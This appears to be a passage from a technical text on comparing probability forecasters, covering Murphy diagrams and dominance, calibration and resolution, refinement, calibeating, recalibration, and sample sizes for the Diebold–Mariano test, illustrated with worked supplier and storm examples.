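Ehm and colleagues applied the procedure to ten artificial forecasters whom Merkle and Steyvers had modelled on members of the public forecasting world events. All ten gave probabilities for the same 21 events. Forecaster 3 dominated forecasters 6 and 8, and forecaster 5 dominated forecaster 10, but in the other 42 pairs neither forecaster dominated. Forecaster 3 had the lowest elementary score over a wide range of thresholds, but four others each had the lowest score at some thresholds. Forecaster 9, for example, was the best for users with thresholds between 2% and 4%.

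Their second case compares two surveys that forecast US inflation, one of professional forecasters and one of consumers, over 129 quarters from 1982 to 2014. Because the surveys forecast a quantity, the thresholds are inflation rates. The professionals did better at low thresholds and the consumers at high ones, so neither survey dominates. Ehm and colleagues suggest that the consumers did better at high thresholds because their forecasts were closer to the high inflation rates of the years up to 1992. At every threshold, the difference between the surveys was small enough to be due to chance.

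The professionals did better in a third comparison, which used their probabilities that the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter. The competitor was a statistical model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Over 186 quarters, the professionals had the lower elementary score at every threshold, so on this record they dominate the model. But the difference was statistically significant only at low thresholds. The professionals also had the advantage of seeing news from within the quarter that the model did not use. The model did relatively better on forecasts further ahead, where such news matters less.

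*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared four institutions' day-ahead forecasts from 2016 and 2017 of whether a solar flare of at least a certain strength would occur.

| Source of the forecasts | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Share of wrong calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.449 | 20.5% |
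| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.515 | 26.3% |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | Infinite | 27.3% |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.587 | 27.5% |

The American forecasts dominate the Korean ones. They also beat the Belgian forecasts on all three measures in the table, but they don't dominate them, because the American Murphy curve is lower at nearly every threshold but not all. Whether the Korean or Dublin forecasts rank higher depends on the scoring rule, because the Korean agency gave a probability of zero to at least one event that happened.

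These results suggest that dominance is most likely when one forecaster is clearly better informed or more skilled. According to *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), which is about insurance pricing, dominance is not to be expected between two models of roughly equal accuracy, such as a neural network and a model built from decision trees. The guide also warns that random variation in the outcomes affects the Murphy diagram.

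In the example, the curves of A and B cross only because three events happened among the 86 questions. If none had happened, and the other 14 questions had turned out the same way, B would have dominated A. Even if each of the 86 events had a 3.5% chance, the chance that none happened would be about 5%. Dominance on a short record is therefore weak evidence of long-run dominance, for which statisticians have developed separate tests.

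### Conditions that guarantee dominance

Some theorems establish long-run dominance from what is known about the forecasters, without a record of their forecasts. The simplest case is a forecaster who always errs in the same direction as a rival, but by less. Suppose the true probability given everything the two know is 70%, the first forecaster says 60%, and the second says 50%. Their advice differs only for users whose threshold for acting is between 50% and 60%. Those users should act, and only the first forecaster tells them to. Ehm and colleagues prove that a forecaster dominates a rival if the forecaster's probability always lies between the rival's and the correct one, or equals either, even if neither forecaster is right on average.

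A second group of theorems is about information. A forecast is ideal for a body of information if it is the correct probability given that information. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, proved that if two forecasters are both ideal, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed one dominates. This is because, given what the better-informed forecaster knows, the event happens with exactly the probability that forecaster states. By the definition of a proper rule, no other number, including the rival's, has a lower expected penalty. This is true whatever the information is, so it is also true on average. The two tie under a strictly proper rule only if the extra information never changes the probability.

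If the rates in the record are the true ones, the corrected version of B, which gives 3.5% on the 86 questions, illustrates the theorem. A is then ideal for someone who knows only how common the events are, and the corrected B is ideal for someone who can also tell the 14 questions from the 86. The correction removes the jump in B's Murphy curve, which now follows A's up to 3.5%, runs below it after that, and meets it again at 50%.

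The less informed forecaster does not have to be ideal. In *Theoretical guidelines for a partially informed forecast examiner*, Tsyplakov (2014) describes an ideal forecast as the best anyone can achieve with the given information. Ehm and colleagues credit Tsyplakov with proving that an ideal forecast dominates every other forecast based on the same information or part of it. The corrected B therefore dominates both A and the original B.

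Krüger and Ziegel (2019) showed in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* that one forecaster can dominate another without knowing everything the other knows. Suppose an event's probability starts at 50%, then moves up or down by 30 percentage points depending on one coin toss and by another 10 depending on a second. One forecaster sees only the first toss and says 80% or 20%, while the other sees only the second and says 60% or 40%. The first forecaster dominates even though each knows something the other doesn't, and their expected Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.24 respectively.

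Their theorem applies to forecasters who are calibrated, meaning that events to which they give 20% happen 20% of the time, and so on for every other probability they state. One calibrated forecaster dominates a second exactly when the first's forecasts are more spread out, in the sense that splitting each of the second's forecasts into more extreme ones with the same average can produce the first's distribution of forecasts. In the coin example, 60% is the average of two forecasts of 80% and one of 20%, and 40% is the average of one forecast of 80% and two of 20%. For yes/no events, this ordering is closely related to what statisticians call refinement.

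Spread helps because of the shape of a user's costs. After a calibrated forecast of *p*, a user with threshold *t* expects an extra cost equal to the smaller of (1 − *p*)*t* and *p*(1 − *t*). As *p* goes from 0% to 100%, this cost rises linearly until *p* equals *t*, then falls linearly. The average of a function with this shape is lower or equal when its inputs are more spread out. The argument depends on calibration, since a forecaster could also spread out its forecasts by adding random numbers to them.

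Krüger and Ziegel found a pattern consistent with this theorem in forecasts of how much the Dow Jones stock index would fluctuate each day. One method used the VIX, an index calculated from option prices, and the other used the size of past daily price changes. Both passed a test of calibration over 3,580 trading days, and the forecasts based on the VIX were more spread out. The data were consistent with dominance by the VIX method, and a test rejected dominance by the other method.

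Miscalibrated forecasters can also dominate one another. Krüger and Ziegel prove this for two forecasters who have the same information and whose forecasts equal the correct value plus random noise. If the noise is as likely to be positive as negative, and tends to be smaller for one of them, that forecaster dominates. They compare two simple methods for forecasting US inflation. One repeats the latest figure and the other averages the latest four, which reduces the noise. For the current quarter, averaging had a mean squared error of 0.89, against 1.41 for repeating the latest figure, and test results were broadly consistent with dominance. The condition on the noise is harder to meet for probabilities near 0% or 100%, because a forecaster who should say 1% can be 20 points too high but at most one point too low.

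### Two advisors with different sources

These theorems rarely help to choose between two real advisors because, as Ehm and colleagues note, real forecasts are hardly ever ideal and the forecasters' information may not be nested. Evaluators often don't know what information a forecaster used, and Tsyplakov observes that they then can't verify that the forecasts are ideal given that information, only test whether they are calibrated. One of Tsyplakov's examples is a central bank with unpublished data. The same problem arises with an AI advisor whose sources the user can't see.

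Even if two advisors are perfectly calibrated, neither may be better on every accuracy measure if they use different sources. Suppose 10 of 100 suppliers will go bankrupt. One advisor reads court filings, which identify 5 of the 10 with certainty, and gives each of the other 95 suppliers a 5.3% chance of bankruptcy. A second advisor tracks shipments, which show that 50 suppliers are safe, and gives each of the other 50 a 20% chance. For any supplier, a company can buy a backup contract to avoid a loss of 100 if that supplier goes bankrupt.

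| Price of a contract | Total cost with court filings | Total cost with shipments | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 250 | Shipments |
| 10 | 550 | 500 | Shipments |
| 15 | 575 | 750 | Court filings |
| 30 | 650 | 1,000 | Court filings |

The Murphy curves cross at a threshold of 11.1%. Knowing which suppliers don't need a contract is most useful when contracts are cheap, while knowing which suppliers are sure to fail is most useful when contracts are expensive. Better calibration would not improve either advisor's forecasts.

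### Dominance over part of the range

A user who faces only some of the possible thresholds needs to compare the forecasters only at those. One forecaster dominates another over a range of thresholds if its elementary score is at least as good at every threshold in that range. It then does at least as well under every proper rule that puts no weight outside the range. B dominates A over all thresholds from 3.5% upwards. A company whose backup contracts always cost between 5% and 40% of the loss they prevent can therefore prefer B on this record without knowing how often each price will come up.

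Weather services often know something about their users' thresholds. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, argue that evaluators should measure performance at the thresholds that matter to users. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where they work, sends emergency services a daily thunderstorm outlook with three categories: none, possible and likely. The categories change at probabilities of about 10% and 30%. An emergency service that acts only when the category changes can compare two forecasters using just those two points on the Murphy diagram.

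A better average score over a range of thresholds is a weaker result than dominance over that range, and it can depend on where the range ends. An evaluator who chose the range after seeing the results could therefore pick the winner. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) gives an example with two invented forecasters, OptimisticOmar and PessimisticPenny, who predict how long something will take to happen. Omar scores better on average over thresholds up to 6 months, but Penny scores better on average over thresholds up to 12 months. Similarly, A has the lower average elementary score over thresholds from 0% to 5%, but B has the lower average over thresholds from 0% to 10%.

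Another approach keeps all the thresholds but restricts the weights. In *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, Delong and Wüthrich (2026) say that curves that do not cross are very rare in practice, and they consider two calibrated forecasters whose curves cross exactly once. They prove that if the forecaster that is better at high thresholds also has the better squared error, it wins under every rule whose weights never fall as the threshold rises. If the forecaster that is better at low thresholds has the better squared error, it wins under every rule whose weights never rise. For calibrated forecasters, the one with the better squared error is the one whose forecasts vary more.

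Their theorem concerns forecasts of quantities such as insurance claims and assumes that the forecasts vary continuously, but the reasoning carries over to any pair of curves that cross once, including those of A and B. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and under it B's gains above 3.5% outweigh A's gains below. Moving weight from lower to higher thresholds can only increase B's lead, so B also beats A under every rule that puts more weight on higher thresholds. The logarithmic weights fall steeply between 0% and 50%, so the result does not apply to them, and A wins under that rule. A user who is sure that low thresholds deserve no more weight than high ones can choose B without specifying the weights further.

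### Questions with more than two outcomes

Questions with three or more outcomes have no comparably simple family of elementary scores to check, for a geometric reason. A forecast for a yes/no question is a point on a line from 0% to 100%, and a user with two options divides that line at one threshold. A user with three options, such as no precaution, a cheap partial one and an expensive full one, may divide it at two thresholds. That user's extra costs are then the sum of the extra costs of two users with one threshold each, so the elementary scores already cover this case.

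Suppose the question is whether a delivery will arrive on time, late or never. A forecast is three probabilities that add up to 100%, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. A user with two options divides the triangle with one straight line. A user who can wait, order extra stock or switch suppliers may divide it into three regions whose borders meet at a point inside. Lines that run all the way across the triangle cannot add up to three borders that stop where they meet, so this user's costs are not a sum of the costs of users with two options. More options allow more complicated patterns, many of which cannot be split into two-option decisions either.

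Ehm and colleagues cite work by Johansen (1974) and Bronshtein (1978) which implies that every proper rule has unsplittable rules arbitrarily close to it. Checking a complete list of building blocks would therefore be about as hard as checking every proper rule.

An evaluator can still break such a question into yes/no questions, like whether the delivery will arrive on time and whether it will arrive at all, and look for dominance on each. The continuous ranked probability score, a common score for forecasts of quantities, similarly adds up the Brier scores for whether the quantity will be at most 1, at most 2 and so on, over every possible cut-off. Dominance on each yes/no question protects users whose decision depends on only one of them, but not necessarily the user deciding whether to wait, order extra stock or switch suppliers, because that user's best choice depends on all three probabilities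 together.

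## What do calibration and resolution say about who knows more?

Unlike A, forecaster B separated 14 risky questions from 86 safer ones, but B gave the safer group a badly wrong probability. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes all forecasting as these two tasks: sorting questions into groups and labelling each group with a probability. Calibration measures how closely the labels match how often events happen in each group, and resolution measures how much those frequencies differ between groups. A user with enough settled questions can correct a wrong label, but can't recover information that the forecaster never had.

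### Splitting a score into parts

To measure the two separately, an evaluator puts all the questions with the same stated probability into one group. For each question, let *f* be the stated probability and *r* the rate at which events happened in its group. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all the questions on which the event happened. Then, averaging over questions,

Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) − average of (*r* − *b*)² + average of (*f* − *r*)².

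The term *b*(1 − *b*) is the base-rate uncertainty, which is the same for everyone who answers the same questions. The average of (*r* − *b*)² is the resolution, which lowers the score. The average of (*f* − *r*)² is the miscalibration, which raises it. Foster and Hart credit this split to Sanders (1963) and Murphy (1972).

The average penalty within a group is (*f* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*), by the same algebra used to show that the Brier score is proper. The average of *r*(1 − *r*) over all the questions is *b*(1 − *b*) minus the variance of *r*, and that variance is the resolution.

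A similar split exists for every proper rule. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, proved that any proper score is the sum of a part that measures calibration and a part that depends only on the sorting. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, divided the second part into uncertainty and resolution and extended the result to questions with more than two outcomes. Write *L*(*f*, *r*) for the expected penalty when a forecaster states *f* and the event has probability *r*. Then

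score = *L*(*b*, *b*) − average of [*L*(*b*, *r*) − *L*(*r*, *r*)] + average of [*L*(*f*, *r*) − *L*(*r*, *r*)].

Neither bracket can be negative, because the rule is proper. Resolution is therefore how much the score improves when each group's own rate replaces the base rate, and miscalibration is how much the score worsens when the forecaster states a different number from the group's rate.

| | A, Brier | B, Brier | A, logarithmic | B, logarithmic |
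|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Resolution (subtract) | 0 | 0.026 | 0 | 0.098 |
| Miscalibration (add) | 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.146 |
| Score | 0.090 | 0.065 | 0.325 | 0.373 |

A is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution. B has resolution under both rules, but the logarithmic score penalizes B much more heavily than the other rule does for forecasting 0.01% when the risk is 3.5%. These figures match the gains found earlier by adding up users' costs. B's resolution accounts for B's gains above a threshold of 3.5%, and B's miscalibration accounts for A's gains below it.

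So B knows more than A, despite having a worse logarithmic score. But we cannot always tell who knows more by separating calibration from resolution, even when both forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

### Two calibrated forecasters who tie

Two other forecasters, C and D, answer the same 40 questions, and both are perfectly calibrated. Of the 40 events, 20 happen. C gives 0% to 8 events, none of which happen, and 62.5% to the other 32, of which 20 happen. D gives 100% to 8 events, all of which happen, and 37.5% to the other 32, of which 12 happen.

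| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Base-rate uncertainty (Brier) | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Resolution (Brier) | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Miscalibration | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.529 | 0.529 |

C and D also tie on the spherical score and on every other scoring rule that treats "yes" and "no" alike, because reversing each question would turn C's record into D's. For example, a question would ask whether a supplier will survive instead of whether it will fail.

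A user who has to act on the forecasts will usually prefer one forecaster to the other. Suppose the questions are about 40 suppliers, and for each supplier the company can buy a backup contract that avoids a loss of 100.

| Price of a contract | Total cost following C | Total cost following D |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 320 | 400 |
| 40 | 1,280 | 1,520 |
| 50 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 60 | 1,920 | 1,680 |
| 75 | 2,000 | 1,800 |

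The pattern is the same as with the advisors who used shipments and court filings. C can identify some of the safe suppliers and is better at every threshold below 50%, while D can identify some of the suppliers that will fail and is better at every threshold above 50%. The two kinds of knowledge happen to improve the Brier score equally.

### Refinement

Calibrated forecasters can be ordered by refinement, which avoids such arbitrary exchange rates. One calibrated forecaster is at least as refined as another if someone who saw only the first one's forecasts could imitate the second by adding noise. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, compares this to passing the forecasts through a noisy channel. The imitation only has to be calibrated and use each probability as often as the second forecaster does. It doesn't have to give the same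 forecast on each question.

Formally, let *p*(*x*) be the share of questions on which the first forecaster states *x*, and *q*(*y*) the share on which the second states *y*. The first is at least as refined if there are probabilities *h*(*y*|*x*), for replacing a forecast of *x* with one of *y*, such that for every *y*

Σₓ *h*(*y*|*x*) *p*(*x*) = *q*(*y*) and Σₓ *h*(*y*|*x*) *x* *p*(*x*) = *y* *q*(*y*).

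The first equation makes each forecast appear as often in the imitation as in the original, and the second equation keeps the imitation calibrated. In the example where two forecasters each saw a different coin toss, one says 80% or 20% and the other says 60% or 40%. The first forecaster can imitate the second by replacing each 80% with 60% two times in three and with 40% otherwise, and each 20% with 40% two times in three and with 60% otherwise. The resulting forecasts are still calibrated. The second forecaster can't imitate the first this way, because adding noise can't make forecasts more informative.

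No one could reproduce D's forecasts from C's alone, or C's from D's. To produce D's forecasts from C's, someone would have to find eight questions on which the event is certain to happen. The best they could do is draw at random from C's group of 32, where the event happens only 62.5% of the time. Someone who sees only D's forecasts cannot reproduce C's 0% forecasts either, because events happen at least 37.5% of the time in both of D's groups.

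The statistician David Blackwell developed the underlying idea in 1951 and 1953 to compare experiments. One experiment is sufficient for another if adding noise to the first's results can reproduce the second's, and the noise does not depend on which hypothesis is true. DeGroot and Fienberg applied this to forecasters by treating "the event will happen" and "it will not" as the two hypotheses and the forecast as the experiment's result. They proved that sufficiency and refinement are the same thing for calibrated forecasters.

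Sufficiency also applies to miscalibrated forecasters, because it ignores the labels. B is sufficient for A, since anyone can imitate A by saying 10% whatever B says. Yet A has the better logarithmic score. Bröcker warns that sufficiency does not determine the ranking of two miscalibrated forecasters, since worse labels can outweigh better sorting. This cannot happen when both are calibrated, because the more refined forecaster then dominates. According to DeGroot, anyone who could consult only one of them would choose the more refined one.

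An evaluator can check for refinement without searching for the right noise by using a test from DeGroot and Fienberg. It is based on second-degree stochastic dominance, a condition economists use to compare risky investments. For each level *s*, the evaluator measures how far each forecast falls below *s*, counting forecasts above *s* as zero, and averages over the questions. The first forecaster is at least as refined as the second if the first's average shortfall is at least as large at every level. The evaluator only needs to check levels equal to probabilities the forecasters stated.

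| Level | C's average shortfall | D's average shortfall | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5% | 0.075 | 0 | C |
| 62.5% | 0.125 | 0.200 | D |

C fails the test at 62.5% and D fails it at 37.5%, so neither is at least as refined as the other. For calibrated forecasters, this test is equivalent to comparing Murphy diagrams. If one forecaster's average shortfall at 37.5% is 0.075 larger than the other's, its elementary score at that threshold is 0.075 lower.

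When neither forecaster refines the other, their ranking can depend on which proper scoring rule is used, even if both are perfectly calibrated. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2025) gives an example with ten questions, five of which resolve yes. One forecaster says 20% on five questions and 80% on the other five. Another says 0% on two, 100% on two and 50% on the remaining six. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second does better on the Brier score, 0.150 to 0.160, but the first does slightly better on the spherical score, 0.1754 to 0.1757.

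Refinement compares two advisors for someone who will consult only one of them, so an advisor who is no more refined than another may still add information. DeGroot describes two calibrated experts who each forecast only 25% or 75%, but whose forecasts together reveal the outcome with certainty.

### Why good calibration is weak evidence

A forecaster who knows the base rate and states it every time is perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart give the example of a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated in the long run, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25.

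An evaluator can make the test harder by checking calibration on subsets of the questions. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) allows any subset, as long as the evaluator can pick each question without knowing its outcome. One such subset is all the days that follow a rainy day. If rain comes in spells, someone who always states the base rate will fail on those days, because it will rain more often than they forecast. In the alternating climate, the forecaster who always says 50% would fail the same check.

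A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even the base rate of the events. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that some procedures produce calibrated forecasts in the long run for any sequence of outcomes, using only the record of past forecasts and outcomes.

One simple version, which Foster and Hart call forecast hedging, works roughly as follows. The procedure allows only round forecasts: 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. For each one, it keeps a running total of how far the number of events has exceeded or fallen short of what the forecasts implied. Because events can't happen less than 0% or more than 100% of the time, there must be either a forecast with no error so far or two neighbours, say 30% and 40%, where 30% has been too low and 40% too high. In the second case, the procedure picks one of the neighbours at random, with odds that balance the two errors. If the event happens,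 a forecast of 40% reduces the error at 40%, while a forecast of 30% increases the error at 30%. If it doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. On average the effects almost cancel either way, so the errors grow too slowly to matter in the long run. Finer steps bring the forecasts closer to perfect calibration.

The guarantee requires the random choice. If an opponent who controlled the weather could predict each forecast, they could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so no forecaster could be calibrated. With the random choice, the guarantee holds for any weather that does not depend on the result of that day's draw.

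No procedure can guarantee a low Brier score in this way. If the events are tosses of a fair coin, every forecaster will average at least 0.25 in the long run. A forecaster scores below the base-rate uncertainty only by finding real differences between the questions. Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing experts by their Brier score rather than by calibration alone.

An expert who switched to the Foster–Vohra procedure would gain calibration but lose all that expertise. Foster and Hart use the term "calibeating" for gaining calibration without losing expertise. The simplest method replaces each of the expert's forecasts with the rate at which events have happened after the same forecast in the past. When B says 0.01%, for example, the replacement is the share of B's earlier 0.01% questions on which the event happened. In the long run, the new forecasts have a Brier score no higher than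 the expert's score minus the expert's miscalibration. This is true for any sequence of events, even if the rates never stabilize.

In a group of *n* questions, learning the rate as one goes along can add as much as 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/*n* to the total penalty, compared with knowing the rate from the start. For B's groups of 14 and 86 questions, these upper limits together come to an average of 0.083 per question. B's miscalibration adds only 0.001 per question, so the long-run guarantee is no use on a record this short.

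Foster and Hart's later paper examines whether these results depend on the Brier score. The calibration result does not, because any procedure that is calibrated in the ordinary sense also drives miscalibration to zero under every bounded proper rule. Calibeating is more sensitive to the choice of rule. As in the ten-question example, a sequence of forecasts can calibeat an expert on the Brier score but lose on the spherical score. The simple method of stating past rates, however, calibeats under every proper rule whose penalties change gradually with the forecast.

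### Should calibration guide evaluation at all?

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of rain every day, learns each outcome before making the next forecast, and is coherent, meaning that the forecaster's probabilities together obey the laws of probability. Dawid proved that this forecaster must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, on every subset of days that an evaluator could choose before the outcomes are known. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's difference between outcome and forecast is zero on average, whatever happened before. The differences therefore behave like winnings in a fair game, and their average approaches zero.

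A coherent forecaster who finds that 80% of temperatures came out above the medians they forecast must attribute this to an extraordinary coincidence. They also cannot recalibrate. If events they gave a 30% chance have happened only 20% of the time, they already knew that when they said 30% today, so changing the figure to 20% would give one event two probabilities on the same information.

Dawid found this hard to accept, because real forecasters are rarely well calibrated and a reasonable person should not give zero probability to something that may well happen. He concluded that forecasters should treat their probabilities as tentatively as the output of a statistical system and be ready to revise them when they conflict with the record, even though revising them this way is incoherent. He admitted that nothing guarantees that the revised forecasts will be better.

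In a comment on Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane accepted the theorem but did not find it alarming. He pointed out that coherence is a very mild requirement. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd day and never on an even one is coherent, and will soon be proved wrong. The theorem also assumes that forecasters have worked out in advance how they would respond to every possible discovery, which no human could do. And because the theorem concerns an infinite future, no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts it.

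The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld was more critical of calibration as a standard. His *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985) argues that long-run calibration cannot favour one coherent forecaster over another, because each is equally sure of achieving it. In the short run, rewarding calibration encourages forecasters to hide what they know. Suppose ten suppliers apply for five government loans, and an advisor believes that each of the five stronger applicants has an 80% chance and each of the others 20%. Honest forecasts will be perfectly calibrated only if exactly four of the stronger applicants succeed, but the advisor can guarantee perfect calibration by saying 50% for all ten. The advisor expects a better Brier score from honest forecasts (0.16) than from saying 50% (0.25).

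Seidenfeld also objects that calibration records can mislead when the questions are connected. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a recession, and twenty suppliers will all fail if it comes and all survive if it does not. A forecaster who gives each supplier a 30% chance of failing has the right probability for every one, but the observed rate will be either 0% or 100%, because the twenty questions amount to only one independent event. *The calibration question*, which addresses the same debate, proposes that people who look back on poor forecasts have to weigh bad luck against their own inadequate knowledge as explanations.

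These arguments are reasons not to use calibration to decide who is the better forecaster, but calibration is still useful to someone acting on the forecasts. In their later paper, Foster and Hart prove that miscalibration, measured with the scoring rule that matches a user's decision, equals the user's regret, which is how much the user would have saved by responding to each stated probability in the best way. For example, when backup contracts cost 1, a company that follows B pays 314 but would have paid 100 by signing them all, so its regret is 214. With a calibrated advisor, the regret is zero at every threshold, so the user can act on the stated probabilities without adjusting them.

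Dawid's puzzle does not arise for that company either. He says the conflict is harmless when the forecaster is a constructed system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because nobody believed the system was infallible. A company can correct an AI advisor's probabilities without contradicting any belief of its own.

### When to recalibrate before comparing

To recalibrate a forecaster after the fact, an evaluator replaces each stated probability with the rate at which the events given that probability happened. This removes the miscalibration and leaves the resolution unchanged. DeGroot and Fienberg show that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, the recalibrated version scores better than the original unless the original was already calibrated. Foster and Hart point out that the same replacement is best under every proper rule, so an evaluator can recalibrate without first choosing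 one.

Whether to recalibrate the advisors' forecasts before comparing them depends on how they will be used. A company that feeds an advisor's probabilities straight into its purchasing system should compare the forecasts as they are, because any miscalibration will affect its purchases. At a threshold of 1%, it should prefer A to B. A company that tracks how often the event followed each probability an advisor gave, and corrects for it, should compare the recalibrated forecasts, where B dominates A. It must recalibrate both advisors' forecasts, since recalibrating only one advisor's would give that advisor an unfair advantage. Recalibration changes nothing for C and D.

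The correction requires enough settled questions for each stated probability. Three events in 86 questions are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 10%, so the company can be confident that B's 0.01% is too low but not that 3.5% is right. The correction also requires the questions to be reasonably independent, as the recession example shows, and future questions to resemble past ones. A new version of an AI advisor may give different probabilities for the same evidence, which would make the old correction useless.

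Recalibration can also mislead when a forecaster uses many different probabilities. If someone gives 40 questions 40 different probabilities, each group contains a single question and its observed rate is either 0% or 100%. Recalibrating on that record would give any such forecaster perfect resolution and a Brier score of 0. Evaluators therefore combine similar forecasts into wider groups or fit a curve that rises with the stated probability. They should also check the result on questions they did not use to work out the correction.

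Recalibration cannot separate questions that the forecaster has lumped together. Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, discusses this as grouping loss, the part of the Brier score that comes from not using all the available information. Suppose an advisor has data showing that half of a group of suppliers have a 5% risk of failing and the other half 35%, but gives all of them 20%. The advisor is calibrated on the group, so recalibration has nothing to correct, but the lumping adds 0.0225 to the group's Brier score. High resolution is evidence that a forecaster knows something about the events, but a forecaster with low resolution may also have information and leave it out of the forecasts. To use that information, the company would have to build a new forecast from the advisor's data.

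## How much evidence does it take to tell two forecasters apart?

On their 100 questions, B's Brier score is 0.025 better than A's, and A's logarithmic score is 0.048 better than B's. Another 100 questions of the same kind could reverse either result. An equal-accuracy test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap this large between two forecasters who are equally accurate in the long run. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995) introduced the standard test, which works with many kinds of scores. It allows the forecasters' errors to be related to each other and to earlier errors, and doesn't require them to follow a bell curve.

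### The Diebold–Mariano test

Suppose that at the start of each month, two advisors forecast whether storms will close a port at any time in the next two months. Storms close it in months 4, 5 and 6, so the answer is yes for the forecasts made in months 3 to 6. The last column shows the first advisor's Brier penalty minus the second's, so a positive number favours the second advisor.

| Month | First advisor | Second advisor | Port closed? | Difference |
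|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | No | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | No | −0.05 |
| 3 | 30% | 50% | Yes | 0.24 |
| 4 | 40% | 70% | Yes | 0.27 |
| 5 | 50% | 80% | Yes | 0.21 |
| 6 | 50% | 70% | Yes | 0.16 |
| 7 | 30% | 40% | No | −0.07 |
| 8 | 20% | 20% | No | 0 |
| 9 | 20% | 10% | No | 0.03 |
| 10 | 20% | 10% | No | 0.03 |

The average difference is 0.082. To judge whether that is large, the evaluator needs its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one record to another. The variance of the ten differences is 0.0142. If the questions were independent, the standard error would be √(0.0142/10) = 0.038, and the average difference would be 2.2 times the standard error. In a long record, two equally accurate forecasters produce a ratio above 1.96 or below −1.96 5% of the time. By the usual convention, the second advisor would therefore be significantly better.

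But neighbouring questions share a month, and the second advisor's four big gains all come from one stormy period. The evaluator therefore also calculates the autocovariance, which is the average product of neighbouring differences after subtracting the mean from each. Here it is 0.0061. For forecasts that look *h* periods ahead,

standard error = √[(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γ₍ₕ₋₁₎) / *n*],

where γ₀ is the variance and γₖ is the autocovariance of differences *k* periods apart. With *h* = 2, the standard error rises to 0.051 and the ratio falls to 1.6. The second advisor's lead is no longer significant. Ten questions are also too few for the 1.96 cut-off, which comes from a large-sample approximation.

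The correction can fail on short records. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that the sum of variance and autocovariances is often negative when forecasts are made several periods ahead, so no standard error can be calculated. Other ways of estimating the variance avoid this, but the choice of method can change the result considerably.

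The test also assumes that the differences behave the same way throughout the record. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, study what happens when the gap in accuracy changes over time. Replacing an AI advisor's underlying model halfway through the record could easily cause such a change.

If A and B's 100 questions are independent, the test gives these results.

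| Score | Average gap | Standard deviation of the differences | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.025 in B's favour | 0.164 | 0.016 | 1.5 |
| Logarithmic | 0.048 in A's favour | 1.289 | 0.129 | 0.4 |

Neither lead is significant. The two rules rank A and B differently on this record, but the record is too short to show that they would keep doing so in the long run. A user with a known threshold may learn more from the same questions. At a threshold of 10%, the company saves 560 by following B instead of A, and applying the test to the elementary score at that threshold gives a ratio of at least 2.4. Using the test this way is legitimate if the company's costs determined the threshold before anyone looked at the scores.

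### How many questions are enough?

If the differences are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error after *n* questions is σ/√*n*. To be significant, an observed gap must exceed 1.96 standard errors. The observed gap varies around the true one, and 80% of the time it falls no more than 0.84 standard errors short of it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of *d*, the evaluator therefore needs *d* to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors, which gives

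*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / *d*².

| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed if σ = 0.15 |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71 |
| 0.02 | 441 |
| 0.01 | 1,764 |
| 0.005 | 7,056 |

Halving the gap between two forecasters quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. A company that settles 40 questions every quarter would need eleven years to detect a gap of 0.01. If the observed gaps between A and B were the true gaps, it would take about 340 questions to confirm B's lead on the Brier score and about 5,600 to confirm A's on the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score requires more questions because B's rare surprises make the differences in that score so variable.

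A standard deviation of 0.15 for the difference between two advisors' Brier penalties is realistic if they often disagree. The difference is (*p* − *q*)(*p* + *q* − 2*y*), where *p* and *q* are the forecasts and *y* is the outcome. If the event's true probability is 50%, the standard deviation equals the distance between the forecasts, so 0.15 corresponds to forecasts 15 percentage points apart.

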